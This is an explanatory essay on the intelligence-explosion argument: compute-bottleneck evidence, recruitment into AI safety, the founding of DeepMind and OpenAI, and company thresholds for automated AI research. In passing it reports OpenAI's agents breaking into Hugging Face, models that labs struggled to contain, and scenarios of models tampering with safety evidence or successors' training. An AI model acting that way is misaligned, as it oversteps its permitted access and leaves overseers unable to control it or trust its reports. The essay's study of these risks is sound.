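In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, by then Anthropic's chief science officer, published evidence that seemed to count against a compute bottleneck. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that the growth in model capabilities in recent years had come mainly from better algorithms. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high.

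In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) worried about what this meant for treaties that rely on monitoring large data centres. backslashN wrote that the figure included the later stages of training as well as pretraining, so dangerous models might soon fit on computers that nobody was watching. Someone replied that the word "most" meant Anthropic's strongest models could have used more.

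But a company may run thousands of experiments to find the method that lets it train a good model with few operations. Kaplan himself called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His figures support the higher estimates of algorithmic progress, but they don't show whether that progress would have continued if Anthropic had stopped adding chips for experiments.

### Lambert's friction

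In his Interconnects post, Lambert bases his case for nearly linear progress on several kinds of friction that he expects to grow as AI does more of the work.

One obstacle Lambert sees is that AI is best at improving a single number, such as how well a model predicts text, while the best researchers balance many goals at once. Scaling laws show that text prediction will keep improving, but not that users will find the model more useful. He estimates that more than 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance. When he was a doctoral student, from 2017 to 2022, people were excited about software that would design neural networks automatically, but it never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than that, but not to replace top researchers soon.

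Running many agents at once creates another kind of friction. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some can use 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If 5 percent of a job can't be split among workers, 10,000 workers finish it only about 20 times as fast as one. An AI could hand out the tasks instead, but Lambert thinks similar models will keep having similar ideas. He also expects people to go on arguing over who gets the chips, which he considers a smaller problem.

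These are believable reasons for an AI workforce to achieve less than its size suggests, but they don't by themselves produce a straight line. If friction wastes half of every gain, a loop that would have improved the software by 40 percent in each round improves it by 20 percent, which is still exponential growth. For a straight line, the losses have to increase as AI gets better, at about the rate in Naam's square rule, where *r* is 0.5. Lambert thinks they do increase, but he has no measurement of how fast. The shape of the line also depends on what he plans to plot, since a straight line in chess ratings is exponential growth in the odds of winning.

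Lambert expected 2026 to feel like a huge step, with much faster engineering work, so a single doubling of the pace at Anthropic doesn't contradict him. A second and third doubling would contradict him if each came sooner than the last while the company's chips stayed the same.

### The measurement that would decide

The two sides disagree about what happens when AI labour grows but computing power doesn't. To find out, a company would need to measure its algorithmic progress over several generations of models and compare each gain with the growth in people, AI labour and experiments. Davidson proposes measuring this progress by training this year's algorithms with last year's computing power, then calculating how much more computing power the old algorithms would have needed to match them.

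Better still, a company could run a direct experiment by giving some of its research teams ten times as many AI agents as the others, but no more chips, and measuring how much faster they improved the algorithms. If those teams barely sped up, compute is the bottleneck. If they sped up a lot, the company would still have to check whether the speedup lasted after the easy ideas had run out, because that is what *r* measures.

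The company would also have to choose the right measure of success. Loss, the score for predicting text, is convenient because researchers can calculate it before the later stages of training, but it can give a very different picture from tests of what models can do. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites Kaplan's post, in which three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The article also reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, without a similar acceleration in capabilities. Someone who calculated *r* from OpenAI's loss might therefore announce an explosion that doesn't appear in the capability scores.

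Outsiders can't do any of this without the companies' help. Anthropic has started to publish how it divides its computing power, and Cunningham and colleagues have listed other figures companies could share, such as the computing power used to train each model since 2024. In late November Davidson was still asking companies to publish the data for his test. The companies have commercial reasons not to. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that METR's assessment, with Anthropic's redactions, came out shortly before Anthropic's planned stock-market listing, which it hoped would value it at $1.4 trillion. A precise account of which algorithms work at which scale could also help competitors, which was Anthropic's reason for the redactions.

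## How the argument drew people in and put others off

Some of the people who now work at these companies first read about the intelligence explosion on a blog or in a story about Harry Potter. Early recruitment was much narrower. In 2003 Yudkowsky wrote *So You Want to be a Seed AI Programmer* for people who hoped to work at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). He wanted brilliant programmers, expected tight competition for any jobs that "nongeniuses" could do, and wrote much of the page to scare people away. By 2025 one funder was spending more than $150 million a year to bring people in.

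### From reading to a job

LessWrong gave the institute far more readers, and some of them soon became involved in its work. Nate Soares left a job at Google for MIRI in 2014 and was running it a year later. Others arrived through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long fan fiction that Yudkowsky began publishing in 2010, in which Harry studies magic as a scientist would.

Over time, other organisations began helping people move from reading about the problem to working on it. 80,000 Hours gives career advice to people who want to do good. University groups of effective altruists hold discussions and retreats, and the MATS programme pairs newcomers to safety research with mentors.

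Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, went through nearly all of these. He read the Harry Potter story at 14 and found LessWrong through it. At Cambridge he joined the effective altruism group, but still expected to go into finance and thought AI safety was "kind of weird and vague". On a call, 80,000 Hours persuaded him that he didn't need to be certain before trying it, and put him in touch with researchers. He nearly took a job at Jane Street, the trading firm where Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated, but spent a year on internships instead and then joined Anthropic.

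Marius Hobbhahn's path into AI safety began in 2015, when someone gave him Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university. Seven years later he won a grant to do safety research, which he said left him with no excuse not to do it. He paused his doctorate, joined MATS, and founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Ryan Kidd read LessWrong at school but did not expect powerful AI soon. He returned to the subject around 2020 through effective altruism and now runs MATS.

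These stories come from *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a post by a grant-maker at Coefficient Giving, one of the field's main funders. The author admits to some cherry-picking. In most of the stories, reading made someone curious, and then friends, mentors or money got that person to change careers. Adam Kaufman, who works at Redwood Research, thinks he probably owes his job to a conversation with its chief executive in a hot tub. *Nobody understands what makes people snap into AI safety* complains about the many rationalists who "believe in AI safety" and do nothing about it.

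### What people credit

In 2023 Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to. It asked them to list the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting any answers.

| Influence | Share who listed it |
|---|---|
| A university group | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
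| LessWrong | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 3% |

At most 49 of the 329, or 15 percent, listed Yudkowsky's writing or LessWrong. The online argument probably reached further than this suggests, because the university groups passed on the same ideas. Someone with Nanda's history could reasonably credit the story, the website, the Cambridge group or the phone call. The survey also favours organised programmes, because the funder found some respondents through groups it paid for, and people who know the funder is asking may remember those groups first.

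In an earlier survey, from 2020, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked 217 people who were doing or considering work on the long-term future how they first encountered effective altruism or related ideas. Their median age at first contact was 20, and the median year was 2015. A friend, relative or other personal contact played some part in 36 percent of cases. A few started with Wait But Why, a popular illustrated blog that had explained superintelligence to a general audience.

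Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* ranks the writings of Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the strongest influences on this group, level with whole organisations. But respondents were also more likely to say that rationalist groups and writings had affected them badly. Rose also points out that the survey could not include anyone the ideas had driven away completely, since they would not have been invited.

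*How to become an AI safety researcher* reports on a smaller set of interviews, which, unlike the two surveys, covered only safety researchers. Everyone interviewed was familiar with effective altruism or the rationalist community, and most were active in at least one. Three people named *Superintelligence* as an important influence, and three named 80,000 Hours.

### How large the field became

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the usual source for the field's size, estimates that the equivalent of 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in September 2025, up from 400 in 2022. The number of technical researchers rose from 300 to 600, and the number of people in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work rose from 100 to 500.

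Some of that rise must come from better counting. The same analysis estimates that the non-technical side grew by about 30 percent a year. At that rate, reaching 500 people in 2025 would have required about 230 in 2022, not 100.

The author searched for organisations with help from Google's Gemini, then estimated their staff from their websites. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI replied that the center had about 18 technical staff rather than the 10 listed. The researcher also thought the count missed many Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety without calling it that. The non-technical figures may be too high. Someone at a Cambridge centre listed as having 25 people guessed that only about a quarter of its work was relevant.

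Interest has grown faster than the field. Applications to MATS rose about 20-fold in three years, and getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. (Transformer is a publication about AI whose main funder is Coefficient Giving.)

### The community as outsiders described it

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, examined this recruitment from outside. She presented the research in progress at Princeton CITP, where she worked on it with Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang. They published the study in 2024. It is ethnographic, meaning that it describes how a group of people live and work rather than testing a hypothesis about them. Ahmed and colleagues asked how a community forms around a set of beliefs and keeps itself going, and identified four mechanisms:

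- **Online community-building.** Forums introduce people to the ideas, and career advisers direct them to jobs.
- **Forecasting.** Predictions about when powerful AI will arrive make the problem look urgent and give members something to argue about.
- **Research papers.** Members turn their moral concerns into technical problems, and often share the results on their own forums.
- **Prize competitions.** Funders offer money for work on questions they care about, which attracts newcomers and shows them which questions matter.

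Forums, courses, prizes and advising reinforce one another. A student who reads a forecast on a forum may take a course, win a prize for a paper written for the same forum, and then advise the next student. Ahmed and colleagues argue that because community members have spread through companies, universities and policy groups, their ideas have a lasting influence on how everyone else discusses AI.

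This fits the career stories well, but the study doesn't measure how many people each mechanism brought in or compare the community with other fields. Most of machine learning also spreads its results through social media and papers that haven't yet been peer-reviewed. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out researchers who work on AI's present harms, so a reader can't tell which of these habits are specific to people who fear an intelligence explosion.

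A deeper objection is to their claim that these overlapping groups form one coherent community with shared values and methods. Hanson, Christiano and Yudkowsky read the same forums but spent years disagreeing about whether an explosion was likely, how fast it would be and what would count as evidence. Knowing how a belief spreads also doesn't settle whether it is true, since people learn correct physics from enthusiastic teachers too.

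The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* that had a clear position of its own. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes the issue's introduction, in which Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf argue that the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" limit what computer scientists can publish. The researchers behind the study were no more neutral about AI safety than the funders who ran the surveys, though that doesn't make their description wrong.

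### How DeepMind met its first investor

The argument also reached people who went on to build AI. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, had been close to these circles for a decade. Around 2000 he worked at a start-up run by Ben Goertzel, and he later suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel. His 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch. He was already running DeepMind in 2011 when, in an interview on LessWrong, he gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028 and called AI his number one risk for the century.

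The investor Peter Thiel was then paying for the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference. According to *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to speak there. In 2010 he gave a talk about what AI researchers could learn from the brain, and put DeepMind's logo on the opening slide, which was the company's first public appearance. He used the talk as a pretext to get a minute with Thiel.

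The *New York Times* reported in 2021 that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to Thiel at Thiel's house in San Francisco. Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess and, according to Business Insider's retelling of another *Times* report, talked about how the bishop and the knight have different strengths but are worth the same. Thiel agreed to meet the three founders the next day and eventually invested about $2.25 million.

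The conference, the meeting and the investment are well established. The chess story is Hassabis's recollection from years later, and it makes a better anecdote than an introduction by a mutual acquaintance, though both could be true. Either way, the founders met their first big investor through an institute that considered unsafe AI likely to end the world.

People have exaggerated some of these connections when retelling them. A forum post stated that *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds AI safety research, replied that he had not invested in the first round. His fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 percent of the company. The author corrected the post, but people who had already read it may well have kept believing that Tallinn helped to start DeepMind.

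### Altman's route from warning to building

There is better evidence for OpenAI, because Sam Altman wrote down his views before he co-founded it. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, from February 2015, he called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He wrote that an AI could kill people without hating them, just as people wash their hands without hating bacteria. He expected self-improving software to add to the exponential progress of programmers and chips. He thought development might look slow and then "go vertical", or that it could be too gradual for anyone to notice. He recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject.

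Altman called for regulation in his second post, a few days later. He thanked several people for reading drafts of both posts, including Muehlhauser, who was still running MIRI, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. In May he emailed Elon Musk, who had recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter the year before. Altman wrote that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. OpenAI was announced in December 2015, and the email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

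Altman's short argument was that superhuman AI could kill everyone, nobody can stop it from being built, and the people most likely to build it are not the ones you would choose, so you should build it yourself. Yudkowsky agreed that it could kill everyone but rejected the conclusion that you should build it. That conclusion depends mostly on the claim that nobody can stop AI from being built, and the blog posts and the email contain little evidence for it.

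### Did the warnings speed up AI?

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested Altman and many others in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when the subject was far from respectable, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

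Some of Altman's reasons are better supported than others. He knows what interested him, and Transformer reports that many prominent safety researchers also credit Yudkowsky's writing. He had no part in DeepMind's funding, but his account of it agrees with the *Times*. His claim about OpenAI is harder to reconcile with the documents. In his first 2015 post, Altman praises Bostrom and doesn't mention Yudkowsky, although Bostrom had been discussing these questions with Yudkowsky since the Extropians list. By 2023 Altman also had a motive to tease Yudkowsky, who was saying publicly that companies like OpenAI would probably kill everyone.

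Even if all of this is accurate, it doesn't follow that AI arrived sooner. In 2017, researchers at Google invented the transformer, the network design behind OpenAI's language models. According to Transformer, training a language model at that time took only a handful of chips, which a university could afford, but no university produced GPT. DeepMind and OpenAI pursued general intelligence while most researchers thought the goal was silly or distant. This plausibly brought powerful models forward by some years, though nobody has a good way of estimating how many.

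People who welcomed these companies could argue that somebody was going to build AGI, and that it was better if the founders had read the warnings. Daniel Filan of METR was less comfortable. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes him as saying that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might suspect that something had gone wrong.

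The surveys can't settle this either, because the funders asked people whose work they valued what had led them to it. Some respondents worked at AI companies, but nobody has surveyed a sample of the engineers who make models more capable to find out how many started with *Superintelligence* or LessWrong. So there is a rough estimate of how many people work on safety, but none of how many people the warnings led to work on capabilities.

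### A page that looked like a parody

In 2017 the programmer Jeff Kaufman, an effective altruist, asked machine-learning researchers what they thought of the risk from superintelligence. He reported in *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017) that many did not know anyone was trying to reduce it. Others associated the effort mainly with Bostrom, Yudkowsky and MIRI. One had a very low opinion of Yudkowsky and, by extension, of effective altruism and anything else that seemed connected with him.

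This researcher relied mainly on the 2003 recruitment page and thought a crank had obviously written it. Kaufman had at first taken it for a parody. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that he was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful", though he wouldn't hold one against an applicant forever. He expected to write the AI in Java. This followed an attempt to invent a new programming language called Flare, which its designers had promised could solve problems no other language realistically could.

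Yudkowsky was 24 when he wrote the page, and it is a poor guide to MIRI's work in 2017. Kaufman knew this, but noted that the old page was much easier to judge than the recent research. He asked Yudkowsky about it. Yudkowsky skimmed the page and said he saw it more as a scientist sees an outdated paper than as something to retract.

One researcher's hostility doesn't show what the profession thought, and Kaufman did not say how many people he had talked to. The argument had put off some experts, but his more important finding may be that many others had still not heard it nine years after the foom debate.

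Academics who did know about it often kept their distance. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most of them had dismissed alignment (giving AI the goals people want it to have) as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared the feeling to suspicion of someone who wants to convert you to a religion. Cegłowski had made the same comparison in his 2016 talk. By 2025, though, Saphra was calling safety a "super, super hot topic" with plenty of students.

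### SneerClub

Other people read the rationalists closely in order to laugh at them. The Reddit forum SneerClub collected their more embarrassing posts, and its archive now sits on another site. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. A SneerClub member who enjoyed the mockery but also took the risk seriously asked the others, *Are they all wrong/ disingenuous?*

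Many replies questioned motives. Some members said that talk of extinction was a way to sell products by making them sound powerful enough to end the world, and that AI safety did for technology companies what greenwashing does for oil companies. Others objected to worrying about superintelligence while ignoring the harm AI was already doing. One compared this to being bored by clean water for Flint, the Michigan city with lead in its pipes, but passionate about water for Mars. When someone pointed out that the signatories included respected AI professors, another member replied that a physicist's endorsement would not make perpetual motion more believable.

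In one reply about the mechanism, a member argued that an AI couldn't go quickly from general intelligence to superintelligence "just by thinking hard enough", because thinking can't replace experiments, testing and repeated revision. This objection is close to the compute bottleneck that economists were trying to measure two years later. An opponent answered that nobody had proposed thinking without experiments, only doing the experiments much faster. The exchange was a promising start to an argument about how fast experiments can go, but a moderator locked the thread and called it "a worked example of why sneerclub is not debate club". Another commenter reported being banned for disagreeing.

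So SneerClub was a poor place to test objections, although some of its objections were good. Its mockery may also have let LessWrong's members ignore the good ones. One member wrote in the thread that they had yet to see AI do anything that people fundamentally couldn't, and did not expect to for quite a while. That prediction now looks poor, because three years later AI was settling mathematical questions that experts had failed to answer for decades.

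### The price of keeping to themselves

People inside the field had similar complaints. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews from 2023 and early 2024 in which experts described, among other things, mistakes the AI safety community had made. According to Transformer, there were 17 experts, and their main complaints were too much theoretical argument and "being too insular". Richard Ngo thought the community had put too much effort into fundraising and private deals. He pointed out that an outsider can't easily tell people who gather power to prevent a disaster from people who simply want power.

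Keeping to themselves had practical advantages for safety researchers. Hobbhahn said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time when models change quickly. A post on LessWrong can get detailed criticism within a day. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. The other common answers were that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to.

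The trouble is that the critics then come from the same circle as the authors. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers for outside scrutiny. None cited an independent replication, an audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim, although nine discussed their own limitations seriously. The sample is very small, and the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 percent within the statistical margin. Navaie was also the only judge of the papers and had no comparison group from ordinary machine learning, which has its own problems with replication. The result suggests that outside checks are rare in safety research, but not that they are rarer there than elsewhere.

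Some readers of Transformer thought the charge of insularity was outdated, since most MATS scholars now publish at the main machine-learning conferences and MATS sponsors one of the largest. Another reader thought the problem was worse, because even when researchers tried to reach the public, they offered raw technical papers and calculations about billions of future lives.

The public argument has drawn in a different kind of recruit, such as John Sherman, a television producer in Baltimore who knew nothing about AI until he read an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* in 2023. He now runs a non-profit that warns people about extinction. But a San Francisco protest against the AI race in March 2026 attracted at most a couple of hundred people, mostly men. In a 2025 poll that Transformer cites, extinction came last among worries about AI in every demographic group, behind concerns such as jobs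 and surveillance.

Transformer argues that the field should take up those worries and build a broad movement. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that such a movement would soon drop extinction, the one issue it was meant to promote, and would waste experts' credibility. The risk of leaving the public to deal with the argument alone became clearer in April 2026, when police arrested a 20-year-old accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. He had written online about existential risk from AI and, according to Transformer, had drawn on the same warnings that inspired Altman to start OpenAI.

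## What the argument did to the culture of the AI companies

Altman and the founders of DeepMind knew the argument for an intelligence explosion before they founded their AI companies. It is harder to tell how much the idea still affects those companies, now that they employ thousands of people and depend on investors, but it has at least reached their safety policies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. All three list AI that automates AI research as a danger, along with more obvious ones such as biological weapons.

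Skill at AI research belongs on a list of dangerous capabilities only if faster research could outpace people's ability to control the results, as Yudkowsky had argued on Overcoming Bias. Writing good training code hurts nobody by itself, unlike helping someone make a deadly virus.

### Where the companies drew the line

Until April 2025, OpenAI grouped self-improvement with a model's ability to copy itself or to act for a long time without direction, under the heading Model Autonomy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives self-improvement its own category because of the risk of a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities". The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has a single threshold for automated research, which a model can cross in either of two ways.

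| Threshold | What counts as crossing it | What the company plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | AI helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Tighten security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
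| Anthropic | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Log and monitor all critical development work, test the models' behaviour, and publish a risk report that an outsider reviews |

Anthropic and OpenAI both define the danger partly as a rate of improvement, but OpenAI's threshold is higher. If a company's models began to improve three times as fast as before, they would pass Anthropic's threshold but remain well below OpenAI's.

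Anthropic's doubling refers to the speed of AI progress, not to how much its researchers get done. In its example, a normal year of bigger computers and better algorithms is worth a ninefold increase in computing power, so doubling the speed means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold increase. The February version of the policy was ambiguous about this, and Anthropic (2026) corrected it in April after readers pointed out the problem. METR estimated in October that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, which is close to the policy's threshold.

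OpenAI's speed test can only confirm an acceleration that has already lasted "several months". Its example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, two of OpenAI's reasoning models, completed in four weeks. If "several months" means three, the company would have trained about three new generations before the test required it to stop. The other test, for a superhuman research scientist, should give earlier warning, but a LessWrong post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, complains that OpenAI never explains how to recognise one. The post also notes that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and hacking risks, while OpenAI alone judged the model's capacity for self-improvement.

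The framework prescribes the same halt for critical hacking ability, and that rule got something close to a test in August 2026, when OpenAI found early signs that Astra might have reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), some work on Astra continued under tighter security, but much of it stayed paused, and the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning remained on hold. OpenAI had already suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

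Those are real sacrifices, so the rules have some effect. But OpenAI decided for itself how much work had to stop and whose evidence to use, and it announced that it would revise the framework. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* had by then reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, a claim OpenAI disputes.

### How Anthropic stopped promising to stop

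Anthropic has changed its rules more than OpenAI has. It issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. In the first version, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research in two. The lower level was AI that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one was a dramatic acceleration of progress. By February 2026 Anthropic was having trouble ruling out the lower level. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but conceded that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy and dropped the entry-level threshold.

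This looks like changing a rule just before it would have applied. Anthropic's explanation was that the danger depends on what every developer does, and that if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. So the new policy separates what Anthropic will do in any case from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not unconditionally promise to follow its own advice to the industry, but it remains free to pause if it thinks it should.

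That advice is the part of the policy that would fit in best on LessWrong. A company with automated researchers should be able to show that not even its chief executive could use them to cause a catastrophe. It should also allow for the possibility that its models have tampered with the evidence for their own safety, since they may be doing much of the research that produces it. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic worries that a model could manipulate the training of its successors.

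Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, covered the automation of machine-learning research, according to AGORA's policy database entry *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024). Google DeepMind (2025) made its definitions of critical capabilities more precise. It also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that can do AI research, because a model can speed up research even if the company never sells it. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, covers research automation and misalignment in the same section. It also introduced "tracked" levels, which prompt the company to assess a risk before a model reaches a critical level, according to the newsletter post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

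### From a warning to a schedule

OpenAI is also trying to build what its framework warns about. In autumn 2025 it announced a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It meant a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had met that goal. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

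If that automated researcher outperforms human scientists, it will meet one of OpenAI's two definitions of Critical, and OpenAI's own rule will require the company to halt until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI partly acknowledges the difficulty. It wants the system to work under human supervision, says that rapid self-improvement is not necessarily something it should pursue, and admits that it does not yet know how to get all the way there safely. It is continuing partly because an automated researcher could also work on alignment.

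Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a more competitive reason in *An Alien Mind*, an essay published the same day. He believes that working towards RSI is the only way to stay at the frontier. He thinks OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research if it tried, but considers RSI and automated alignment research more urgent. He also writes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. Three weeks later he asked the world to help slow the research he directs, by joining Hinton and Bengio in signing the September paper on the intelligence explosion. He signed in a personal capacity, as Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close*.

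Anthropic has not set a date for full self-improvement. *When AI builds itself*, its June 2026 paper, treats it as something that may happen and describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, AI does most of the development while people choose the direction and judge the results, which is where Anthropic thinks things are heading. In the third, AI builds its successors alone, and small faults in today's models might grow from one generation to the next until people lose control.

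The paper also says Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. But training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and somebody would have to decide what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic could pause alone immediately, but it thinks this would mostly change which company was in front.

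Some of the change is in daily work. The paper quotes an employee who had not written any code for about five months. According to another remark, colleagues used to ask each other for small favours, but they now talk less because Claude is faster and asking it leaves nobody owing a favour. In a third, an employee feels on good days that "nothing I do matters", and on bad days, when everything breaks, no longer knows what they have been doing. Anthropic chose which remarks to print, so they are poor evidence of the general mood, though a company that only wanted to advertise Claude would probably have left out the last one.

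Preventing the risks of self-improvement has also become a job. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was advertising for a specialist to do this, at a salary of $295,000 to $445,000, according to *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), an article in the German magazine *Der Spiegel*.

### What researchers said in interviews

Companies write their policies and announcements for an audience. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers anonymously to find out what they themselves believed. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and five worked at other companies or non-profits.

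Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, which came up in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other AI risk worse. In 17 interviews, people worried that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or control it. Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

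People could take the risk seriously without expecting an explosion. In 16 interviews, people gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven discussed computing power as a possible limit, though some of them thought engineers could overcome it. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can already produce plenty of both.

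The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the lab researchers, who mostly saw a clear path to automated research. Everyone at a frontier lab said they regularly discussed self-improvement at work, and some said their leaders encouraged this. One doctoral student said that academics who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor explained that in universities, people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. One lab researcher found it ironic that academics seemed less aware of the issue than many politicians.

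The figure of 20 out of 25 is weak evidence about AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about six in seven did not take part. They found seven participants by searching for papers with terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and eight through conference workshops, one of which was about self-improving models. The other ten came through personal contacts, including people from MATS, the safety training programme. The interviewers looked for people who disagreed with one another, but people who dismiss the subject are unlikely to spend an hour discussing it. Before asking about risks, the interviewers also asked participants whether they had read *AI 2027*, and summarised it for those who hadn't.

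One author identified the themes alone, and Claude sorted the transcripts for the charts, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have reached the same counts. The contrast between labs and universities is more interesting than the total, but it comes from a handful of people on each side.

Participants disagreed about "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from companies or governments. One participant, a forecaster, said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the explosion people fear. The companies' thresholds have this problem. OpenAI can measure whether progress takes "a fifth of the time it took in 2024", but nobody knows whether the danger begins there. Nearly all participants preferred rules requiring companies to disclose more.

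### Models that stay inside

Field and colleagues also asked whether a company with an AI that could do AI research would sell it. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep it and a fifth expected them to release it. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for those who expected such systems to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments. In 12 interviews, people said that selling the model would help competitors, and in 10 they pointed out that chips serving customers can't also run experiments. Those who expected a release mostly thought the companies would need the money.

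In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Those models were far more powerful than the public ones, and the companies had struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. They also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

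The claim that "many" employees were worried came without a number, and the most worried employees have the most reason to talk to a reporter. But neither company dismissed the concern. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Anthropic's last point follows from the argument about an intelligence explosion. A model that nobody outside the company can use can still help build the next one. The people in the 2025 interviews expected companies to hold models back to get ahead, while the employees in the Axios report were considering it for safety. Outsiders couldn't tell the two apart, because in both cases the strongest models would be doing AI research out of public view.

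### Would the companies have done this anyway?

The companies now use the forums' vocabulary and share many of their worries, but that doesn't prove the forums had much influence, because money might explain it instead. A former lab researcher told Field and colleagues that $100,000 of computing power might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries, which would appeal to people who had never read Good or Yudkowsky. It appeals to investors too. Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that aims to build self-improving AI, raised more than $650 million within a few months, according to Schlak. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* suggested that even the June paper was marketing and contained an argument for buying more computing power.

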